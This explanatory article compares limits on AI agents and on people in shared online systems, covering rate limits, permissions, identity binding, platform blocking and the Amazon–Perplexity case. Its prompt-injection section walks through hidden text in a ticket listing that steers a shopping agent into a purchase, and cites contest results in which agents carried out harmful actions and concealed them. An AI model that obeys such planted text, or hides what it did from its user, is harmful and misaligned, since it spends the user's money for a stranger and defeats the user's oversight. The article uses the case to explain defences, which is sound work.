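# Limits on AI agents and limits on people in shared online systems: rate limits, permissions and accountability

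## What does it mean to hold an AI agent to different limits than a person?

A shared online system is a website or service, such as a marketplace, wiki, code repository or ticket shop, whose many users depend on the same capacity, attention and trust. A ticket shop's servers can answer a limited number of requests at once. A wiki has volunteers who can check only so many edits in an evening, and readers who rely on those edits being honest. The people who run these systems wrote most of their rules for human visitors, who click slowly and usually have something to lose if a site bans them.

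AI agents now use the same online systems as people. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and carries out actions in other systems to reach a goal someone has given it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots, which deal only with their user, and from traditional software, which cannot adapt to an incomplete instruction as an agent can. Automated visitors called bots have used the web for decades, but most repeat one narrow job, such as copying a competitor's prices. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that those bots mostly did things no human user could do alone, whereas an agent can keep to tasks that its user could perform and has a right to perform. An agent can also go far beyond those tasks. A site owner who knows only that a visitor is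 automated can therefore predict rather little about what it will do.

Crawling triggered by a user's action grew more than fifteenfold during 2025, according to network data cited in *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark of how ready online shops are for agents. Site owners must either apply their existing rules to this traffic or write separate ones. A separate rule is an asymmetric constraint, meaning that it applies only to agents or sets a different limit for them than for people.

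### The parties to a ticket purchase

Suppose Ana wants to go to a concert with a friend and tells her assistant agent to buy two tickets for at most €200 in total. The assistant hands the search to another agent, which compares seats and prices on several ticket sites, and the payment to an agent that specialises in paying. Three agents are now acting on an instruction that Ana gave to only one of them.

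| Party | Who it is | In Ana's purchase |
|---|---|---|
| User | The person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts; legal writers say "principal" | Ana |
| Operator | The person or organisation that runs the agent | The company that hosts her assistant; other companies may run the search agent and the payment agent |
| Developer | The company that built the model or the agent software | Possibly the same company as the operator, possibly its supplier |
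| Platform | The owner of the shared system | The ticket site |

The roles can overlap. If Ana installs and runs agent software on her own laptop, she is both the operator and the user. Many operators may also build products on one developer's model. Chan and colleagues use the term "agent instance" for a model and its supporting software, set up for one user with its own history and tools. Two instances of the same product can behave differently and serve different people, so a platform may have reason to treat them differently.

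### How an agent reaches the service

An agent can reach the ticket site by three routes, and each of them gives the platform a different view of who has arrived.

An application programming interface (API) lets software use a platform without going through pages and buttons designed for people. The agent sends a structured request, such as a search for two adjacent seats on a given date, and receives structured data in return. The platform chooses which functions to offer and commonly requires a token, a piece of data, usually signed, that a service accepts as proof of identity or permission. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes two newer conventions that work through such interfaces. Agents use the Model Context Protocol to find and use outside tools, and Agent2Agent to communicate with one another and pass on tasks. However, a site has to issue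 keys, restrict them, monitor their use and replace them when they leak, which Marro and colleagues think is too much work for most small sites.

A cloud browser is an ordinary web browser on a remote computer. An agent operates it by reading pages, clicking and filling in forms, so it doesn't need a special interface to the site. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes one that keeps working after the user closes her own computer. It keeps its own cookies, the small files sites use to recognise returning visitors, and has no access to the log-ins on the user's device. When a site requires a password, the user types it into a secure form that passes it to the remote browser without showing it to the model. The agent then works in the signed-in session until it expires or the user clears it.

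The remaining route is the user's own logged-in browser. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* recommends a Chrome extension for tasks that need the user's existing profile, open tabs and signed-in sessions. Perplexity, an AI search company, offers a browser, Comet, with a built-in agent. The US appeals court that examined Comet, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), said the agent takes screenshots of what the browser displays, sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, and receives instructions on where to go next. The requests still reach the shop from the customer's machine, through the customer's account.

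That last arrangement is the hardest for a platform to recognise. Srinivasan (2026), in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement*, notes that any program can claim to be Chrome in the line of text that identifies a browser to a site, and that Amazon's core complaint against Perplexity was that Comet did this. An undeclared agent is one that uses a service without identifying itself as an agent. Cloud browsers are easier to recognise when their operators cooperate. OpenAI's, for instance, signs its requests so that a site can verify their origin.

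A single product may also reach a platform by more than one route. OpenAI's Dots, personal agents launched in late September 2026, each have a cloud computer and a browser and can connect to more than 4,000 applications, according to the French-language report *Les sites web tel qu'Amazon, Delta et JPMorgan Chase ferment leurs portes*. A limit on a platform's API alone would not cover what the same agent does through the browser.

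### Who is this, and what may it do?

Authentication checks who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that party may do. Websites often combine the two for people by letting a customer who logs in with the right password do everything the account allows. With an agent, a valid login doesn't establish that the agent may do all of those things. If Ana gives her password to the assistant, the ticket site authenticates Ana's account, but the login doesn't show who is using it. Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* reports that the chief financial officer of JPMorgan Chase told investors in October 2026 that some agents move money with shared login credentials, a method he called "not secure" and that the bank blocks where it can.

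In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) treat authentication and authorisation as separate design problems. For authentication, they ask what would count as strong proof of an agent's identity, and who issues and withdraws its keys. For authorisation, they ask how to grant an agent only the rights its task requires when nobody can fully predict which actions the task will take. A clerk's duties are more or less known in advance, but an agent that has to work out how to buy two concert tickets may need a seat map, a queue page, a discount code or a new account. The draft covers only agents inside organisations, where an employer controls both the agent and the systems it touches, and leaves outside agents from untrusted sources for possible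 later work. Ana's assistant belongs to that harder group, because the ticket site has no record of it. NIST has since published a summary of the comments, and its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* invites further feedback on a rolling basis.

Authorisation can also be partial. OpenAI's cloud browser asks the user for permission to visit a new website and, separately, for confirmation before a payment or a booking, so a user can let the agent into a site without letting it buy anything there. Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026), in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, list what a service would need to know about any agent, including whom it acts for, what exactly that person authorised, and for how long, none of which a password establishes.

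Two parties can authorise an agent. Ana can permit her assistant to use her account, and the ticket site can permit agents on its pages, but one may agree while the other refuses. Amazon sued Perplexity over such a conflict. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a federal district court issued a temporary order in Amazon's favour because Amazon had not authorised the access, whether or not its customers had. The appeals court lifted that order in August on a different ground. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) explains that the judges saw the agent as a tool and the customer as the one who "accesses" the site under the federal anti-hacking statute. They expressly left other laws and other facts open. The outcome depended on which party had acted, a question that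 rarely arises when a person uses a site directly.

### What a site can ask of automated visitors

The web's oldest general rule for automated visitors is a text file called robots.txt. According to *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, Martijn Koster devised it in 1994 after crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines, overwhelmed his website. The file names a crawler and lists the addresses on the site that it may or may not fetch. Compliance is voluntary. Koster, Illyes and colleagues write in *RFC 9309*, the formal standard, that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". The format also has no way to express rules about actions other than fetching. A ticket site can use the file to ask crawlers to stay away from its checkout page, but not to specify that an agent may hold two seats for ten minutes and must get a person's approval before paying for them.

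Marro and colleagues propose a successor that could express such rules, a file named agent-permissions.json. In their sample rules, an agent may click the "Post" button at most ten times in an hour, may not click any element the site has marked off limits to agents, and must ask a human before following a link. Compliance is voluntary, as it is with robots.txt. They expect the file to help with agents whose makers would comply if they knew the rules, and to let site owners concentrate on blocking the rest. That expectation seems fair for a shop that wants agents' business. It is weaker for sites that depend on advertising, which Marro and colleagues concede may not want that business at all.

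The sample rules contain two of the three kinds of constraint that matter most for agents. A rate limit, such as the ten posts an hour, caps how many actions a party may take in a given time. A permission allows a party to perform a stated kind of action on a stated resource, and its scope is how much it allows. Ana's instruction, if someone translates it faithfully, has the narrow scope of buying two tickets to this concert for no more than €200 in total, while her full account password has a very wide scope.

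The other kind, identity binding, is a verifiable link between an agent's actions and a person or organisation that answers for them. Chan and colleagues divide it into two steps: authenticating a legal identity, then attaching that identity to the agent or its actions. They compare it to a car's licence plate, which connects the vehicle to its owner through a registry. The comparison also helps with a common worry about privacy, since a plate does not show the owner's name to everyone on the road. A binding could likewise stay sealed unless a court needed it, or reveal only that some real person answers for the agent.

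A platform that adopts one of these constraints still has reason to adopt the others. If the search agent has permission to look up prices but no rate limit, it can query the ticket site thousands of times a minute without exceeding its permission. If the payment agent has a perfect identity binding but unlimited permission, the site will know whose agent bought forty tickets, but neither constraint will have prevented the purchase.

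### Different does not always mean tighter

Discussions of limits on agents tend to assume that separate rules are stricter, and many are. Since September 15, 2026, Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, has by default blocked agents from pages with advertisements on sites that newly join its network, while letting search crawlers and human readers through. According to PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages*, there was not yet a robots.txt-style opt-out directive for agents, "only a block". United Airlines forbids third-party personal agents from booking its flights, according to Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents*.

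Other rules favour the agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains how site owners can let its signed traffic past defences that would stop an unknown program. Marro and colleagues' manifest can direct agents to an API that ordinary visitors never see, and Wikipedia has long had separate rules for approved bots. A site may also be more lenient with agents than with people for one action and stricter for another. A ticket site might let a registered agent check seat availability sixty times a minute, a rate at which it would cut off a person reloading the page, but refuse the agent's payment until Ana has confirmed it.

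The same rule can also restrict agents and people unequally. Everyone may face a CAPTCHA, the test in which a visitor picks out traffic lights or types distorted letters, but its purpose is to stop software. Engadget reports that such checks interrupted Meta's shopping agent Muse at Walmart, a Meta partner that says it had not meant to stop the agent. It also reports that the property site Zillow admits its defences sometimes catch agents it permits. Uniform rate limits have a similarly unequal effect. A cap of ten posts an hour barely affects a person, but an agent can reach it within seconds. Comparing the written rules is therefore not enough to tell whether a platform restricts agents or people more.

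### Instructions from strangers

Prompt injection complicates all of the above, because it exploits a weakness in agents that has no close counterpart in people. An attacker places text where an agent will read it, and the agent follows it as an instruction. The attacker needs no access to Ana or her account. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) explains that the attacker only has to put the text in a web page, email, document or database record that the agent will come across during its work. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the problem to the underlying technology, which does not inherently distinguish instructions from data. It likens the model to a "confusable deputy", a helper with real authority whom an outsider can trick into using that authority. The same post, quoted in Infosecurity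 Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, warns that such attacks "may never be totally mitigated".

Estimates of how often these attacks succeed vary by test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent both did the harmful thing and concealed it. Every model failed, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 19 models, found that 19.6% of attacked runs ended in a compromise when judged by an AI model, and 15.4% when judged by a fixed set of checks. Both papers' rates cover only cases in which an attacker was trying, so they don't measure how likely an ordinary errand is to go wrong.

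In Ana's case, the attack could be as small as a line of white text on a white background in a reseller's listing, telling any shopping software that this pair of seats, at €195, is the only valid offer. The search agent reports the seats as the best match, and the payment agent buys them. The seller has steered Ana's purchase, but the sale looks legitimate to the ticket site because she is a real customer, the permission is real and the price is under €200.

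## Why might agents need tighter limits than people?

A platform that treats agents more strictly than people should be able to say which difference between them justifies each rule. Agents can act very quickly, which is a reason to limit how many requests they make but not to demand their users' names. Agents are also prone to following instructions that strangers hide in text. That is a reason to restrict what they may buy, since slowing them down would do almost nothing to prevent the problem.

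### Human slowness as an unwritten limit

*The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web* (Rinehart, 2026) describes a human shopper as "rate-limited by biology". Suppose 10,000 people are using a ticket site at once, each making two requests a minute, and the owner buys enough servers to handle those 20,000 requests a minute. If each person instead sends an agent that makes 20 requests a minute, the total rises to 200,000, ten times what the servers can handle. Even if only one person in ten switches to an agent, the load nearly doubles to 38,000, because the 1,000 agents make 20,000 requests and the remaining 9,000 people make 18,000.

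The site may already have had a written limit of, say, 60 requests a minute for each account, and none of these agents breaks it. If all 10,000 people had used their full allowance at once, the site would have received 600,000 requests a minute and collapsed. People never came close, because the pace at which they read and click kept their requests far below the limit. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that a position paper Cloudflare published in November 2026 also argues that site owners plan their capacity around human limits that agents do not share.

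An overloaded site has to refuse some requests. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) gives the example of a service built for 100 requests a second that receives 200. The service can drop requests at random, which works but may turn away visitors the owner wants. Random dropping also gives more capacity to whoever sends more requests. Suppose half of a site's 10,000 visitors use agents, and those agents make 100,000 of the 110,000 requests each minute. The agents get about 91% of the capacity, and the 5,000 people who click for themselves share the remaining 9%. A rate limit on each visitor prevents this.

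A rate limit is less effective if it applies to each agent separately, because one user can run many copies of an agent at once. Ana can look at one seat map at a time, but her search agent can run as twenty copies, each working at an ordinary pace. A limit on each copy then allows twenty times as much activity in total. This is a reason to set one shared limit for everything that acts for the same user.

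Agents also don't get tired. At two requests a minute, a person who browses for an hour makes 120 requests, while an agent that runs all day makes 2,880. A per-minute limit would not detect the difference, which is a reason for daily or weekly caps. Queues and long forms used to deter visitors who didn't much want the tickets. They work less well on agents because agents, in the words of the paper that Rijo describes, "put up with friction no person would".

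### Attempts and identities that cost almost nothing

People stop searching when another try isn't worth their time. A one-in-a-thousand chance of saving €50 is worth five cents on average, and hardly anyone would spend a minute on it, but it is worth trying for an agent whose extra request costs a tenth of a cent. *The Coasean Singularity*, an economic analysis of agents in markets by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, points out that agents can weigh thousands of options without giving up other uses of their time, and can keep going after repeated failures far more cheaply than people can. A 2026 report by the Greek news outlet InfoCom, *Η Cloudflare βλέπει τα bots να περνούν μπροστά από τους ανθρώπους online*, contrasts a person who visits five websites before buying something with an AI service that may examine 5,000. Those figures are an illustration, not a measured average, but it is hard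 to dispute that agents examine more sites than people do.

A quota on attempts or a small charge for each one would restore some of the lost restraint. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, told investors that the company wants to charge agents "fractions of a penny for every request", according to The Stack's *AI is taking over the internet. Cloudflare's ready to cash in*. Unlike a quota, a charge lets a user with a good reason for 5,000 requests make them all. It is less effective against someone who expects a large profit from each success, such as a ticket reseller.

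New identities are also easy to create. Cloudflare notes that a client blocked by a site can return under a new account with no damage to its reputation. People have always been able to do this, but it took them some effort. Search Engine Journal quotes Cloudflare as saying that free trials are easy to offer to a person but hard to offer "when one human can spin up dozens of agents under their control". Posing as many people in this way is called a Sybil attack, and the risk of one is a reason for identity binding wherever a platform hands out something per person, such as a trial, a vote or a two-ticket allowance.

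Agents' lack of personal exposure to sanctions also supports identity binding. Ana would mind losing her ticket-site account, purchase history and place in the queue, but her agent has no stake in them. A ban or fine can change what the agent does only if it affects a person or company that controls the agent and has something to lose.

### One mistake, many copies

Suppose 10,000 people each have an independent 1% chance of misreading a price on a redesigned ticket page. They will make about 100 mistakes in total, and almost always between 70 and 130, so the site can staff its refund desk accordingly. Now suppose 10,000 agents run on the same model, and there is a 1% chance that the new page confuses that model. The average is still 100 mistakes, but either all 10,000 agents will misread the price or none will.

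Real agents fall between these cases, since they have different instructions and histories. Still, a limit on each user's agent does little against a shared error, because every copy may be well within its limit when it goes wrong. The site would do better to restrict permissions at first, for instance by letting only a small share of agents complete purchases on the new page. It would also need a way to identify and suspend every agent that runs on the faulty model.

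Prompt injection lets an outsider deliberately cause many agents to make the same error, since a hidden line in a reseller's listing can mislead every agent that reads it. Shahidi and colleagues expect the incentive to exploit agents' decision rules to grow as agents handle more trade, much as website owners learned to manipulate search rankings. A rate limit offers little protection when a single purchase does all the harm. Narrow permissions protect users better, as does requiring the user to confirm the seller before the agent pays.

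### What the traffic figures measure

The most quoted evidence for limiting agents is the automated share of web traffic. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) puts this share at more than half of the traffic reaching sites on its network, with agents the fastest-growing part. Shrivastava's *AI bots are reshaping the internet as human traffic loses dominance* gives 57.5% for June 2026, and Search Engine Journal gives 60.6% of requests for web pages in the week to August 10. The last figure includes search crawlers and security scanners, so the share from agents is lower, probably by a lot.

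Most automated traffic in 2025 did not come from AI bots. PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic as internet grows 19%* attributes 47.9% of page requests to non-AI bots, 43.5% to people, 4.5% to Google's main crawler and 4.2% to AI bots. By that count people were already a minority, which is hard to reconcile with Prince's announcement in June 2026 that bots had overtaken them for the first time. InfoCom reports that Prince himself called the data "messy". Cloudflare sells tools for blocking and charging bots, so it benefits if these numbers alarm site owners.

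AI companies run some crawlers to collect pages for training models and others to fetch a page when a user asks for something. TechnologyChecker's *AI Adoption Trends Q3 2026* compiles each purpose's share of the traffic from Cloudflare's data.

| Purpose of the request | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training models | 40.8% | 47.6% |
| Mixed purposes | 55.6% | 38.9% |
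| Search | 1.3% | 8.3% |
| A user's action | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| Undeclared | 0.5% | 1.6% |

These figures are shares of requests from verified AI crawlers only, and the September 2026 data are provisional, according to the companion page, TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026*. The training figures need particular caution because published estimates differ widely. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, put training at 22% of crawler requests in spring 2025, while an earlier Cloudflare post put it at nearly 80% in July of that year. The gap is presumably due more to relabelling of mixed-purpose crawlers than to changes in crawler behaviour.

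The share of AI traffic that comes from users' actions has doubled in a year but remains small. In 2025, AI bots and Google's crawler together made 8.7% of page requests. If 1.8% of those came from users' actions, they made up less than 0.2% of all page requests. This rough estimate misses agents that work inside a user's own browser, which a site may well count as people. Still, nearly all the measured load from AI comes from crawlers that no individual user sent, and missing some agents in the count doesn't show that agents create a heavy load.

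Cloudflare found in July 2025 that requests from ChatGPT's user-directed bot rose and fell each day, while training crawlers' traffic was erratic. The daily pattern suggests that the bot's requests followed people's habits. The number of people using the bot still limited how many requests it made. This limit will weaken as more users give agents standing tasks, such as watching all night for returned tickets.

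A ticket site that has trouble with training crawlers therefore has a good case for limiting those crawlers, but a much weaker one for limiting Ana's assistant. Crawlers and assistants aren't always easy to separate, though. Pattison and colleagues observe that an agent asked to choose a restaurant may itself scrape reviews from many pages or hand that job to a sub-agent, which gets its task from another agent and not directly from the user. To the site, such a search can look much like a crawl.

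### Wikimedia's expensive third

Bots can put most of the strain on a site even when they make a minority of the visits. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025), from the foundation that runs Wikipedia, describes sharply rising demand since early 2024, especially for the 144 million images, videos and other files on Wikimedia Commons. A passage from it, reproduced in jsr6720's *Robots all the way down*, attributes at least 65% of the most resource-consuming traffic to bots, which account for about 35% of page views. By those figures, bots generate about three and a half times as much of this traffic per page view as people do.

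Wikimedia keeps copies of popular articles in caches, which are fast stores close to readers, and everything else in its two main data centres. When a famous person dies, millions of people open the same article, and the caches absorb most of the demand. Crawlers fetch any address they find, including pages nobody has opened in months, so more of their requests reach the main data centres. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia* describes the delivery network as "optimized for humans". A limit based only on page views would not account for most of this extra load.

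*Mining the commons*, an article in Internet Policy Review, argues that small donors are now subsidising commercial AI training. That may be right, but Wikimedia's own evidence does not establish it because, as heise online's *AI scrapers strain Wikipedia* points out, the foundation does not say who operates the bots. Weinberg (2025), in *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline*, found that bots had disrupted many online museum and library collections, but not all, and tended to arrive in bursts.

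American courts have considered how much load justifies stopping a crawler. In 2000, a court barred Bidder's Edge, a site that gathered auction listings, from crawling eBay, although its crawler accounted for only about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. In a later case over mass emails to Intel's staff, the California Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim because the sender had not damaged or impaired its servers. Pattison and colleagues, who recount both cases, note that such claims remain rare and difficult to win because the platform must prove harm.

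### Cheap to write, slow to check

Adding servers doesn't help when the scarce resource is volunteers' attention. Suppose an open-source project has ten hours a week to check reports of security bugs, and each report takes an hour to check. If a report takes five hours to write, people send only those they think are worth the effort, and the project can keep up with ten a week. An agent that writes a report in three minutes can produce 100 in the same five hours, and checking them would take the project ten weeks.

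The quality of reports matters as much as their number. If each report takes an hour to review, reviewers spend four hours per real bug when one report in four is correct, and twenty hours when one in twenty is. A false report can take as long to dismiss as a true one takes to confirm, because someone has to try to reproduce the bug. In May 2026, engineers at Cloudflare wrote that deciding which bugs are real is one of the hardest parts of this work, and that AI scanners and AI-generated code had made it harder.

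The curl project, which makes a free data-transfer program built into a great many devices, stopped paying for bug reports at the end of January 2026 after a stream of machine-written reports about flaws that did not exist. The decision reduced the incentive to send worthless reports, but it also ended payments to human researchers who found real bugs.

Reviewers can also use AI models, which should narrow the gap, but someone still has to decide whether to trust the result. The gap is a reason to cap how many unchecked contributions one party may have open, and to make permission to submit depend on earlier work that reviewers accepted.

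Job markets could develop the same problem. If 1,000 people each apply for ten of 100 vacancies, an employer receives 100 applications on average. If everyone's agent applies for all 100, each employer receives 1,000 applications for the same number of jobs. Each applicant still has a reason to apply everywhere, because applying for fewer jobs than everyone else lowers their chances. Shahidi and colleagues predict such congestion, but they also expect agents to make searching and matching easier, and they leave the net effect as an empirical question. The case for limiting agents in job markets is theoretical for now, unlike the case for limiting crawlers on Wikipedia.

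### Limiting the behaviour instead

Almost every harm described so far comes from something a visitor does, such as making too many requests or submitting unchecked work. A platform could limit that conduct no matter who is responsible for it. Cloudflare argues for this approach because "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans", and sees no meaningful difference between an assistant that books concert tickets and a person who would have booked them by hand. A platform that limits conduct also respects users' claim to delegate tasks they could have done themselves.

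Such a rule spares the platform from having to sort people from software, a process that also burdens people. According to Cloudflare, the number of security checks shown to visitors rose from 2.14 billion a day in 2023 to 5.35 billion in 2025. Sorting is also getting harder, even in principle. Lee and Elmore report in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* that a single visit often passes from a person to an agent and back, as when someone browses a shop and lets an assistant handle the checkout. A platform with separate rules would have to switch between them mid-visit.

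Limits on conduct work well when the platform can detect and count the acts that strain it. Crossref, which maintains a shared index of scholarly publications, introduced a rule of this kind in July 2026. *Refining REST API limits for improved stability and reliability* (2026) explains that the limit now depends on the type of request. A query takes the same computing work to answer whether a person or an agent wrote it. Crossref expects the change to affect a small number of users who send large volumes of complex requests, and most others not to notice.

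The same approach could solve much of the ticket site's problem. A limit of two requests a minute would annoy people, who often click five times in a row and then stop to think. A limit of 120 an hour would allow those bursts, but an agent making 20 requests a minute would reach it in six minutes. The site could apply this limit to everyone, and few people would notice it.

The limit fails when a user spreads the work over many accounts. Fifty agents, each working at a human pace from its own new account, can all stay within a limit that one fast agent would exceed. The platform can enforce a limit on their total only if it can connect the accounts, which requires knowing something about who is behind them. Some platforms therefore give more access to clients that identify themselves. Shopify's *Bots and agents should identify themselves via Web Bot Auth* announces stricter rate limits for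 bots and agents than for other visitors to the shops it hosts, with the strictest for those that don't sign their requests. Wikimedia, in limits it was still finalising in March 2026, allowed 500 API requests an hour from unidentified clients, 1,000 from browsers that had not logged in and 10,000 from authenticated bots.

Unreviewed output is harder to limit than volume because a maintainer who receives a bug report can't tell whether a person read it before it was sent. The project can ask every sender to tick a box confirming that they reproduced the flaw, but an agent can tick it too. A cap of three open reports per sender would work without this confirmation, but it would also slow down a skilled researcher who has found ten real bugs.

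Sites funded by advertising can lose revenue when an agent visits in place of a human reader, even if it opens the same articles at the same pace and costs no more to serve, because nobody sees the advertisements. A limit on volume can't recover that revenue, since the loss comes from the visitor being an agent rather than from excessive use.

Prompt injection is the clearest reason to treat agents differently from people. Hidden text led Ana's agent to buy €195 seats, and no limit on behaviour would flag the purchase because the site received a single, ordinary-looking order. The site could ask every buyer to confirm the seller's name, but a person who clicked through the listing has already had a chance to see it. Ana has not, so the question is worth asking when an agent places the order.

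## May a platform refuse or slow an agent that its own user has authorised?

A confirmation question at checkout still lets Ana's agent buy the tickets, but some platforms want to keep such agents out even when their customers have authorised them. In September 2026, customers who had authorised Meta's assistant Muse to shop for them at Amazon began to see a pop-up saying that an "unauthorized AI agent" was breaking the shop's conditions of use. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon had asked Meta to remove the shop from Muse and that Meta had declined.

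American law mostly leaves Amazon free to do this. Whether it should is disputed, and both sides have good arguments.

### The case for letting the agent in

Pattison and colleagues argue that anyone entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an authenticated agent, a principle they call delegation. On their account, a delegate has no claim of its own. When Ana's agent requests a seat map, it exercises a right that Ana already holds, so blocking the agent amounts to blocking Ana. A patient's surrogate similarly exercises the patient's own authority over treatment.

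The medical comparison overstates what Ana loses. A surrogate decides because the patient can't, whereas Ana could buy the tickets herself in twenty minutes. But a customer who can't see the seat map or manage a long form loses much more from a ban, and for that person the comparison is close.

The agent must also stay within what its user authorised and obey any limits that would bind the user. An agent that collects pages to train its developer's next model while it shops for Ana exceeds its authority and loses the protection. Platforms worry that training crawlers would otherwise get in by posing as assistants.

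The second principle, transparency, applies to both agents and platforms. Agents should identify themselves and the people they act for, but if a person could have visited anonymously, an agent need only show that someone authorised it. Platforms should disclose which agents they admit, which they block and why.

The platform's duty matters most when a site slows agents down without telling anyone. Suppose the ticket site adds five seconds to every page an agent opens. An agent that compares 40 listings takes 200 seconds longer, and the good seats sell before it finishes. To Ana, her assistant just seems bad at buying tickets. She can't object to a restriction she doesn't know about, and she may conclude that the site's own assistant is better. An open refusal would have done her less harm, because she could have bought the tickets herself or gone elsewhere.

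### A test for restrictions

Under the third principle, proportional restriction, a platform may limit agents only in response to concrete risks. The evidence can be past incidents, audits or observed misuse, or safety tests that reveal a credible way for harm to happen. Pattison and colleagues borrow their test from constitutional law, where courts use it to review what governments do. A restriction must meet three conditions:

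1. **Connection:** it is well suited to achieving its stated aim.
2. **Necessity:** no less restrictive measure would achieve the same aim.
3. **Balance:** its costs do not outweigh its benefits.

Suppose the ticket site bans all agents to protect its servers. Fewer agents would mean fewer requests, so the ban is connected to its aim. But it isn't necessary, because a limit on each user's requests would protect the servers and still let Ana's agent shop. If the site says instead that it wants to stop resellers, the ban may not be connected to its aim, because it blocks agents that declare themselves but not a reseller's undeclared ones.

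A better rule is a per-user limit of 120 requests an hour, shared by everything that acts for that user. With 10,000 visitors, this keeps the average load within the ticket site's capacity of 20,000 requests a minute. Cutting agents to 12 an hour would fail the necessity condition because the shared limit already protects the servers. Keeping the limit at 120 an hour at three in the morning would also fail it if only 500 people were on the site, since each could then make 40 requests a minute without exceeding capacity.

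A fresh confirmation at checkout is meant instead to catch purchases that hidden text has steered the agent into making. It serves that purpose as long as the question reaches Ana and her agent can't answer it for her. Her €200 ceiling is no substitute, because it let the €195 seats through. If the operator already asks her the same question and can show the site her answer, asking again is unnecessary. Whether the check is justified also depends on how much it inconveniences her. A tap on the phone seems a small inconvenience for checking a €195 order, but if the site holds seats for only ten minutes and Ana is in a meeting, she loses them. The site could reduce that risk by holding an agent's seats for longer.

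The test's main weakness is that nobody is in a position to apply it. People can challenge a government's restriction in court, but no one reviews a ticket site's anti-bot settings, and the site holds the evidence about load and fraud. Pattison and colleagues propose the principles as a basis for new law, and until that law exists a platform can ignore them. Their standard of evidence is also open to dispute. It accepts findings from safety tests but rejects speculative "what if" scenarios, and a shop and an agent's developer will often disagree about whether a newly discovered flaw is a finding or speculation.

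### Whom the agent works for

Platforms that block agents often make their own. Insurance Journal (2025) describes two of Amazon's agents. "Buy For Me" lets people shop across brands from inside Amazon's app, and Rufus recommends products and manages shopping carts.

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, explain why this should worry users. They define a platform agent as one that a platform company controls and designs to serve the company's interests. An agent advocate represents only the user, and could run on the user's hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. Kolt and Lazar also co-wrote the paper arguing for access, so the two papers are closer to a single line of argument than to independent support.

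Critics of platform agents expect people who rely on one for everyday purchases to stop checking prices and sellers. The platform could then steer them towards its own products, or towards sellers who pay it to do so. Leaving would get harder every year, since a new agent would know nothing of the user's history. An agent advocate would make leaving easier, because it could compare shops and watch for attempts to manipulate its user.

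A shop that offers its own agent and blocks everyone else's has a commercial motive, whatever reason it gives. Pattison and colleagues would let it restrict agents for real security reasons but not use security as a pretext for favouring its own product. One test is whether the shop holds its own agent to the same rules.

Amazon told a judge in January 2026 that its shopping agent differs from Perplexity's and that comparing them is a distraction (Mealey's, *Amazon, Perplexity Wage Battle Over Importance Of Agentic AI Shopping Bots*, 2026). The distinction is fair for Rufus in Amazon's own shop, where it needs no other company's consent. "Buy For Me" is harder to distinguish from Perplexity's agent because it involves other brands. Amazon says outside agents should respect a business's decision not to take part, and the same principle should let those brands refuse Amazon's agent.

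But a right of access would not by itself give Ana a loyal agent. Muse belongs to Meta, one of the companies that Kapoor and colleagues expect to build platform agents. They also say that AI companies such as OpenAI want to become platforms. A law that made Amazon admit Muse might just move Amazon's customers from one self-interested intermediary to another. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask for other measures too, including public access to computing power and to AI models that platforms don't own, open technical standards, and rules that stop platforms from shutting out competitors.

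### Why platforms want the final say

The platform's simplest argument is that it owns the site. Businesses can usually choose whom they deal with, and in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) the US Supreme Court affirmed that a company generally has no duty to help its competitors. Customers also agree to terms when they open an account. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026).

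An Amazon spokesperson quoted by Constantin compared agent companies to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. The comparison suits a company that advertises shopping at Amazon as a feature of its own product. It fits less well when Ana orders in her own name through the shop's own checkout and uses software to fill in the form. Pattison and colleagues answer the ownership argument by pointing to screen readers and ad blockers, which change how people use a site and have long been protected by law. They add that a company that presents itself as an open marketplace has a weaker claim to dictate how people reach it. Their reply is more convincing against Amazon than against a small shop, whose customers can easily buy elsewhere.

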